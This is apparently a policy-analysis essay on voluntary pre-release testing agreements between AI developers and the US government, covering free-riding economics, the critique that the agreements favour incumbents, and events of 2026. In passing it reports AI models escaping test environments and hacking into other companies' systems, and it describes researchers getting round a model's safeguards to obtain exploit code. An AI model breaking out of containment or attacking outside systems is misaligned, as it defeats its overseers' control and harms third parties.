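To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that a mandate would cost each developer 100, the agreement costs 20, and there is a 30% chance of a mandate. Refusing has an expected cost of 30, so the first developer signs. If its signature reassures legislators and the chance of a mandate falls to 10%, a rival's expected cost of refusing is only 10, while signing still costs 20. The rival is therefore better off refusing, unless being a holdout brings additional costs of more than 10.

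The table shows the rival's choice under this and other assumptions, all of them illustrative.

| What happens after the first signature | Chance of a mandate | Cost of signing | Cost of being a holdout | Total expected cost of staying out | Rival's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat stays the same | 30% | 20 | 0 | 30 | Sign |
| The threat falls | 10% | 20 | 0 | 10 | Stay out |
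| The threat falls, but customers and officials penalise holdouts | 10% | 20 | 15 | 25 | Sign |
| The threat falls, but a template makes signing cheap | 10% | 8 | 0 | 10 | Sign |
| The threat grows | 40% | 20 | 0 | 40 | Sign |

The same agreement can therefore attract rivals or let them free-ride, benefiting from the weaker threat without contributing. The result depends on how much of the threat remains and how much pressure holdouts face.

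The threat could also grow, as in the last row, because a voluntary agreement can show legislators that testing is practical. Karnofsky hoped the RSPs would have a similar effect. He reasoned that regulators could more easily require a safeguard if many developers had adopted it, and that voluntary practice could become a "floor" for the law. A developer that expected this would have more reason to sign.

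These sums assume that a signatory avoids the cost of a later mandate, perhaps because the law treats the agreement as compliance. Laws don't usually exempt signatories this way. If the mandate also applied to signatories, the first developer would pay 20 for the agreement and still face a 10% chance of paying 100. Its expected cost would be 30, the same as if it hadn't signed. Even the first developer would then have no clear reason to sign out of fear of a mandate, and it would need some other benefit, such as help finding flaws in its models.

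A voluntary scheme can work even if some firms free-ride. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms. Each earns 100 − (10 − *e*)², where *e* is its emissions, so without any policy each emits 10 units and earns 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and earn 64 after paying it.

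If both firms volunteer, each cuts its emissions to 8 and earns 96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target alone and earns 84, while the other carries on as before and earns 100. If neither volunteers, each earns 64. A firm therefore does better by staying out if it expects the other to volunteer, and by volunteering if it expects the other to stay out. In the stable outcome, one firm signs, the other free-rides, and the regulator still meets its target. Dawson and Segerson found the same pattern with many firms, where generally only some take part.

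A tougher target makes the scheme more fragile. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, a firm that volunteers alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax. Both firms may then stay out.

The comparison between pollution and AI fails in one important way. A polluter can make up for a rival's emissions by cutting more of its own, but extra tests on Claude won't reveal what xAI's next model can do. A government that wants to know what every frontier model can do therefore still has a reason to pursue the remaining developers after the first has signed, which makes free-riding harder than in the pollution model. However, legislators might mistake signatures from a few well-known developers for a sign that the whole industry is cooperating.

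Dawson and Segerson also assume that the regulator is certain to impose the tax if the firms miss the target. AI developers have rarely faced a threat that definite, and they can try to weaken it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models this by making the chance of a law depend on a contest between environmental and industry lobbies. An AI company can lobby against a bill instead of signing an agreement, or do both. Segerson's review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018), covers several scholars who think voluntary schemes work best when the threat of regulation is strong.

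A mandate would end this kind of free-riding because it applies to everyone. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the race between companies might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that competition can push companies to be safer but can't ensure that every relevant developer adopts safe enough practices. Meta, for instance, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

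### What would confirm or refute the view

If one agreement brings other developers in, rivals should sign fairly soon after the first developer, with no separate event to explain their decision. The best evidence would be documents or testimony showing that a rival opened talks because a competitor had signed or because customers had started asking about an agreement. Public statements are weaker evidence, since the first signatory likes to think it influenced the others and they seldom want to admit it.

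If several developers signed at once after a long gap, that would count against the view that one agreement brings in others, especially if something had just alarmed the whole industry. This may be what happened with the agreements of May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced systems had caused a stir among US officials in the preceding weeks because they could make hackers much more dangerous. The companies might have signed for that reason even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never signed agreements. The earlier agreements could still have sped up the process by providing a text and a testing team with some experience.

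Kelly's remark in July 2024 further complicates the test. If every leading developer had already committed to working with the institute, a later signature might just fulfil that commitment, regardless of what competitors had done since.

Each mechanism also predicts something more specific:

- If the template matters, later negotiations should be shorter and the texts should resemble the first one.
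- If visible refusal matters, developers should be quicker to sign where the government publishes the names of signatories.
- If customers matter, companies that sell to banks and public agencies should sign before companies that mainly serve the public.
- If government pressure matters, the last holdouts should sign after contact with officials, even when their competitors have done nothing new.

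If holdouts were free-riding instead, they would stay out while the chance of a binding law fell, with no obvious loss of customers, staff or government business. If they then signed as soon as a mandate became likely again, the threat of law would explain their decision better than their rivals' example.

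## The case that the agreements favour signatories or delay binding law

Some critics think safety agreements protect established companies, which help write the tests and may receive favours for signing. Others think the agreements change very little and give politicians an excuse not to pass a law. Many of these critics were reacting to the wider system of voluntary review that the White House set up in the summer of 2026, so their arguments don't always apply to the agreements themselves.

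### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a way of gaining market power that they called raising rivals' costs. A company loses money when it cuts its own prices to drive out competitors. It may be cheaper to make the competitors' business more expensive, for example by lobbying for a product standard that the company already meets. The company can profit even if its own costs go up, as long as the market price rises by more than its own average cost. The strategy can work even if the competitors stay in business, as long as they charge more or sell less.

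Suppose, with invented numbers, that every AI developer has to spend $20 million a year on government tests. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns $100 million. If start-ups raise their prices to cover the cost, the large developer might be able to charge 1% more without losing customers. It would then take in another $100 million and be $80 million better off after paying for the tests.

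A voluntary agreement doesn't by itself put rivals at a disadvantage, because a company that doesn't sign doesn't have to take the tests. But if the tests became compulsory or customers started to insist on them, companies that helped to design them would have an advantage over those that didn't.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a law that would make tests compulsory. Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. No agreed measure exists yet, and Khan points out that whoever defines one also decides what counts as dangerous. Even a neutral law from Congress would in effect be an industry regime if its benchmarks came from a few developers. Khan thinks developers'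 influence over the benchmarks would last longer than any influence over the statute.

Some influence by the developers is unavoidable, because they employ most of the people who understand the models. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI. But CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, so smaller companies could not see what the larger ones were helping to create.

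Still, shaping a test may give a signatory only a limited advantage. A test of whether a model can break into a corporate network is about equally hard for every model of the same ability, although a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare for it. Monitoring rules leave more room for favouritism. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, but one that publishes the model's parameters can't see what people do with them. OpenAI's proposal for incident reporting has this problem. Khan expects open-weight models to escape the rule as a result, which would help OpenAI's competitors.

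### Fears of "government-approved" AI

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order (the June 2026 order) inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that get them early. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described an earlier draft as an extension of CAISI's testing agreements. Officials presented the resulting August framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

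Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would entrench closed models that customers saw as "government-approved". A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that a variety of smaller companies attended the White House meeting that day.

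The framework left out open-weight models for now. That could help their developers, since they don't have to wait for a review. But some of these developers told Nolan that the exclusion could also hurt them, because customers might prefer a model that officials have examined.

There was little sign of this in the market by August. In CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, said that finance and other regulated industries were especially keen on open models because they could use them to build their own security tools. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited in the same article, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service offering many models, fell from 55% to 33%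 between January and June 2026.

Those figures predate the August framework, so they don't measure its effect on demand. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and many were probably looking for lower prices. But the figures show that open-weight developers were gaining ground while their largest closed competitors had testing agreements with CAISI.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* makes the fullest argument that the new system protects incumbents. Companies that have spent billions of dollars on AI want the government to defend their position. The June 2026 order has officials design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. It doesn't define a trusted partner, and the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to be chosen. On this view, well-connected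 companies may prefer informal dealings with officials to a law because officials are easier to influence.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. Adam Conner made almost the same criticism from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which led the company to withdraw both from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened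 to Anthropic.

These events support the charge of licensing, but they count against the view that signing protects a company. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed before all their rivals, and they were the two companies whose launches the government restricted. A testing agreement gives a company little protection against political favouritism or retaliation. Conner warns that officials could favour any company they liked, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, and hold back its competitor. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly warned that a government that vets models could punish companies it dislikes.

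Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported similar remarks in September 2026. Ferguson said companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption from competition law were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion, days after Dario Amodei had asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown with Anthropic's rivals.

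Ferguson was therefore warning about possible future rules, and he did not criticise the testing agreements. In August he had called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw more danger to competition in the supply of chips, power and construction.

Large developers can also act against competitors more directly. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A ban would remove a cheaper product from the market, which a testing agreement cannot do.

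### What a company might get for signing

A developer that joins the voluntary review helps the government choose the trusted partners who get early access to its model. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that this lets officials favour some organisations over others, since those without early access may be less prepared for a new kind of cyberattack. The partners benefit directly, but the developer can also gain if its best customers are among them, because early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a power company.

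OpenAI had asked for much larger rewards in March 2025, when it sent the White House proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) suggested a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the government knowledge and, where appropriate, access. In return, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already proposed that year, and "glide paths" to government contracts. Start-ups could join as well as large companies. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

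| What OpenAI proposed for participants in March 2025 | The position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| One point of contact in the federal government | CAISI took on this role for testing in June 2025 |
| Testing at secure federal sites, and classified information about threats | CAISI's agreements allow classified testing; NIST has announced no promise of intelligence |
| An easier route to government contracts | NIST has announced no link between signing and contracts |
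| Protection from liability and from state laws on frontier safety | Congress had granted neither |

The government adopted the parts of the proposal that made testing easier, though it may have planned to do so anyway. As far as its published documents show, it did not adopt the parts that would have given signatories the greatest advantage.

OpenAI then approached California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025 to treat developers as already complying with the state's requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Lehane argued that federal testers had access to secret information and national security expertise that no state could match.

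Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI at the time, but most of their American rivals would probably have qualified through the European code. The European Commission's list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Google and Microsoft, and xAI had signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign the code. The proposal would therefore have put some pressure on Meta but given OpenAI and Anthropic little advantage over the others. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford, which would have spared start-ups the cost of complying.

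SB 53, the bill then before the California legislature, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. The more serious problem with the exchange was that, as far as the public knows, CAISI's agreements do none of these things, and a company can leave them. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the more lenient of two sets of rules.

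Newsom did not agree to the exchange. He signed SB 53 seven weeks later (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but signing a testing agreement doesn't make a company compliant.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. Under its June 2026 proposal, Congress would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override state laws on the same risks. Every developer covered by the federal law would get this relief, whether or not it had signed an agreement. Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI had the methods to enforce a federal one. In August 2026, according to Alex Goryachev, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after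 one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test and reached another company's systems.

Reason (2026) reported in March that the White House had also asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development. An order from the previous December had tied federal broadband funding to states not enforcing AI laws that the administration considers onerous. Neither measure depends on whether a company has signed a safety agreement, so neither gives a rival a reason to sign.

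### Voluntary action that heads off a law

In 2000, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out an economic theory for the second complaint, that the agreements delay binding law. In their theory, people who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so an industry can discourage them by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require. Maxwell and his colleagues found that American companies cut their toxic chemical emissions more where conservation groups had more members, and the threat of regulation was therefore greater.

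Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 50, and a campaign that is sure to succeed would cost 30. The net gain would be 20, so the campaigners go ahead. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 25, a law would add only 25 more, less than the cost of the campaign, so the campaigners give up. The companies avoid half of what the law would have required, and the public is also better off, with 25 instead of 20.

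This kind of self-regulation can therefore be good for everyone, as Maxwell and his colleagues found under certain conditions. But the public has to know what it is getting. If it thinks the companies' measures are worth 25 when they are worth 5, it gives up a law and gets only 5. Much of the criticism of AI agreements is about this mistake. Outsiders can't read CAISI's agreements or the August framework, so they can't tell how much safety either provides.

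Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy of the August framework. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group said in a post quoted by Nolan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Forlini that the decision not to publish the framework was "baffling", and wrote on X that the country couldn't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

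Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, was more worried about enforcement. Canada had signed a French-led declaration on AI safety with other governments and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". Although the declaration had many signatories, his objection applies equally to an MOU that either side can abandon.

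*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* similarly called companies' own voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among six ways of governing AI. It treated testing by UK AISI as a separate case. A government tester at least sees the model first-hand.

There is some evidence that politicians treat voluntary promises as a substitute for law. Baker Botts reported that the administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Trump was describing the industry's approach at the time of the September accord, which is a joint pledge. The evidence about agreements with single developers is weaker.

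California provides the best evidence on whether the agreements delay binding law. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in the same week that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, on 29 September 2024. His veto message mentioned the institute's work on guidance about national security risks, so federal activity played some part in his reasoning. But he didn't mention the agreements, and his main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Exactly a year later, while both agreements were still in effect, he signed SB 53, a less strict bill, so the agreements at most helped to delay a California law by a year.

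### The FRONTIER Act

Congress also remains interested in regulating AI. On 23 July 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. It would give the Commerce Department authority over the most advanced models. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", rather than inside the national security establishment.

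The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties depend on their size, regardless of whether they have an agreement with CAISI.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
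| Spending on AI development over the past three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year | The same, plus an assessment by an independent verifier licensed by the government |

The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework. A verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and would have to prove its independence from the industry to get a licence. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases also welcomed emergency powers over the most advanced systems.

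The FRONTIER Act would set one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Some critics of the industry dislike this provision. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, strongly opposed an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A delay in Congress helps those who prefer state laws, because those laws stay in force.

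The House sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it there in September. Most bills never leave committee, so the bill's slow progress doesn't show that the agreements are holding it back. Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, gave as a reason to act that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

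### Was a law available?

Defenders of the agreements can reply that they take far less money and political effort than a statute. CAISI tests models on a budget of $10 million a year, and officials can sign an MOU without a vote in Congress. Legislators can work on a bill at the same time, as Obernolte and Trahan did. But an agreement that is easy to make is also tempting for a government that wants to announce something without a political fight, so this reply shows only that a government can pursue both agreements and legislation.

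A better reply is that a law needs people who know how to test models. Khan found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed law depend on methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI would also let a company release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had the staff to test on time. An earlier draft of the House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget. Voluntary agreements give officials one of the few ways to gain testing experience before such a law takes effect. Commerce officials would also need that experience under the FRONTIER Act, because they would have to judge whether each private verifier's methods were adequate.

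The voluntary system could also give legislators something to copy, which is one of the best arguments for voluntary testing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, advises congressional staff working on AI bills to read the June 2026 order closely. The August framework and CAISI's agreements are harder to study because they are not public, and this weakens the argument.

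The last reply is that no federal law was on offer, so the agreements can't have replaced one. Just Security argues that courts would have quickly blocked any licences imposed without a basis in statute. The administration was reluctant to adopt even a voluntary order. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. By the time Trump signed the order in June, officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary measures were the "ceiling" of the administration's policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and soon be obsolete, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared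 US tests, sources say*.

This reply is convincing for the federal government, where the realistic alternative to voluntary testing was usually no testing, or the sudden use of other powers such as the export controls on Anthropic. It doesn't work for the states, because California passed a law of its own. OpenAI tried to use its federal agreement to avoid that law's requirements, and if Newsom had accepted, a voluntary deal would have replaced a binding rule.

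### Where the two complaints conflict

The two complaints are hard to combine, because an agreement that changes nothing can't put rivals that refuse to sign it at enough of a disadvantage to shut them out.

An agreement could do little for safety and still be commercially valuable. For example, a quick government test might reassure a bank without making the model any safer. Both complaints would then be partly right, but showing this would require evidence that customers care about the test, and so far there is very little. An agreement might also be weak at first and later become the basis of a law that burdens smaller companies, in which case the critics who worried about delay would have been wrong.

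The critics also disagree about new rules. Thierer and Ferguson are suspicious of them, while Trahan and Americans for Responsible Innovation want rules that companies can't refuse. A statute could raise rivals' costs far more than a voluntary agreement, because the rivals would have to comply. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by exempting any developer that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. Khan warned that audits and tests of the kind OpenAI proposed could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to become a frontier developer. For a company at the bill's threshold, though, the cost would probably be modest. Even a $10 million first audit would be 1% of what the company had already spent.

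## Did American rivals follow, and why?

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST announced all three agreements on the same day. Meta had still not signed in June 2026, when it said it expected to do so soon, and it is unclear whether it did. A shock in spring 2026 that made the government want early access to every leading developer's models fits these dates better than the example set by OpenAI and Anthropic.

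| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign with the US AI Safety Institute |
| January 2025 | President Trump takes office |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to lead national security evaluations of AI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview but limits who can use it |
| 4 May 2026 | News reports describe White House plans to review new models before release |
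| 5 May 2026 | NIST announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on AI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a milder version |
| 12 June 2026 | The government restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switches them off worldwide |
| 23 June 2026 | The New York Times reports government pressure on Meta |
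| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June 2026 | The government lifts its restrictions on Anthropic |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 more widely |
| 21 July 2026 | Google announces a cybersecurity model that it had already shown the government |
| 4 August 2026 | Officials present the August framework to companies, including Meta |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies, including Meta, sign the September accord |

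NIST announced the agreements on 5 May, but that date does not show when each company signed. The three may have signed weeks apart, and NIST may have waited until it could name them all. They may also have let CAISI test some models without a signed agreement, as Google DeepMind did in Britain.

### From Mythos to the May agreements

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to trusted organisations, mainly for defending their own systems.

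On 4 May, news outlets reported that the White House was considering an executive order on new models. Axios described the idea as possible "pre-clearance". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described it as a mandatory review and reported that Mythos had prompted it. NIST announced the three new agreements the next day.

Officials had just forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced Burns and was still new to the job on 5 May, so either the companies negotiated very quickly or the talks had begun before Fall arrived.

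### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that other technology leaders had called the president as well as David Sacks. The industry got much of what it wanted in the shorter review period, although some industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead of 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

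The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. A developer would also be able to ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", the kind the 30-day review covers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models the order covers, using a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore fall outside the order, although CAISI tests for that too. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

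The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It doesn't mention CAISI's agreements, and developers don't need one to take part. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, through NIST. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that some officials had wanted to keep national security work on AI with the traditional security agencies.

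Signing with CAISI in May therefore didn't settle a developer's dealings with the rest of the government. TechTarget also cautioned that the new review was voluntary "on paper" but that officials might expect companies with government contracts to take part.

### The restrictions on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had already spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

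On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

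The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit.

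If that is right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to shut down Fable in particular. The Center for AI Safety partly defended the government. Anthropic itself considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so an easy way round them would be a serious problem. The Amazon method was much narrower than that, at least by Anthropic's account, and nobody had found a technique that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

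Officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Dario Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Developers may therefore have less freedom to refuse such requests than the word "voluntary" suggests.

On 26 June the government let around 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The controls had also affected the NSA, which was using the latest version, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered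 both extremely strong.

Anthropic also made new promises. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic itself said it would give government testers earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It would also give the testers computing power, staff to work alongside them and access to the models' safeguards. It wanted the law to set the same rules for all frontier developers.

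Signing an agreement had not protected Anthropic, but the episode made refusing to cooperate look risky to its rivals, because the government had shown that it could take a company's best product off the market within hours. As Bove pointed out, Anthropic had another reason to make peace with the government. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about another shutdown.

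### How OpenAI and Google released their next models

Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time an administration had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

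OpenAI had expected to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but not to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It agreed to the approvals, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The wider release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

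Adam Conner's view that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic is plausible, but the cooperation began before the shutdown. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The shutdown may still have made OpenAI more willing to accept strict limits.

Google had less trouble, at least in public. On 21 July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model meant to help defenders keep up with AI agents that find vulnerabilities quickly. Google had given the government access to it before release, according to Forlini. It might have done so under its May agreement with CAISI, in response to the June order, or simply to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's.

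Both companies were working with officials before the August framework existed. Their behaviour in July shows how far developers would go under informal pressure, so it is hard to credit the signed agreements alone for their cooperation.

### Meta, the last major developer outside

The May announcement didn't immediately draw attention to Meta's absence. Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier developer now took part in the government's tests, counting five companies and leaving out Meta. If being visibly missing from the list of signatories puts pressure on a company, Meta faced little of it that day.

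Meta had recently become more relevant to the testers. It had built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs unit, without publishing the weights. Officials who wanted to study the model closely would therefore need Meta's help. The company had its own testing programme, which it described that month in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

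On 23 June, The New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for review (see also Moon, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, 2026). Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed to this, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). A Meta spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company shared the goal of "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to sign an agreement soon.

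Brennan didn't explain why Meta had waited. The Next Web suggested that Meta might want to protect the designs it was spending heavily on, and noted that a recent breach had put some of its training secrets at risk. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI and Google also have valuable secrets, and both signed. Meta may also have wanted different terms, or started negotiating later because it had only just released a closed flagship model.

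It isn't entirely clear which agreement Brennan meant. The Next Web discussed CAISI's agreements and the June order together, although a company could join the order's review without signing with CAISI. The August framework didn't exist yet, so Brennan probably meant an agreement like the ones Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed.

Meta's attendance at the White House meeting on 4 August doesn't show that it had signed. Officials were presenting a voluntary framework that companies could still decline to join. The chipmaker Nvidia also attended, although NIST had not named it in either of its announcements of signatories.

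The next day, news outlets reported that one of Meta's models had hacked into another company during testing. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) linked the hack to similar incidents at competing companies and warned about using unreleased models internally. The hack gave officials another reason to want an agreement. But a test shortly before release might not have prevented it, because the model was already running inside Meta.

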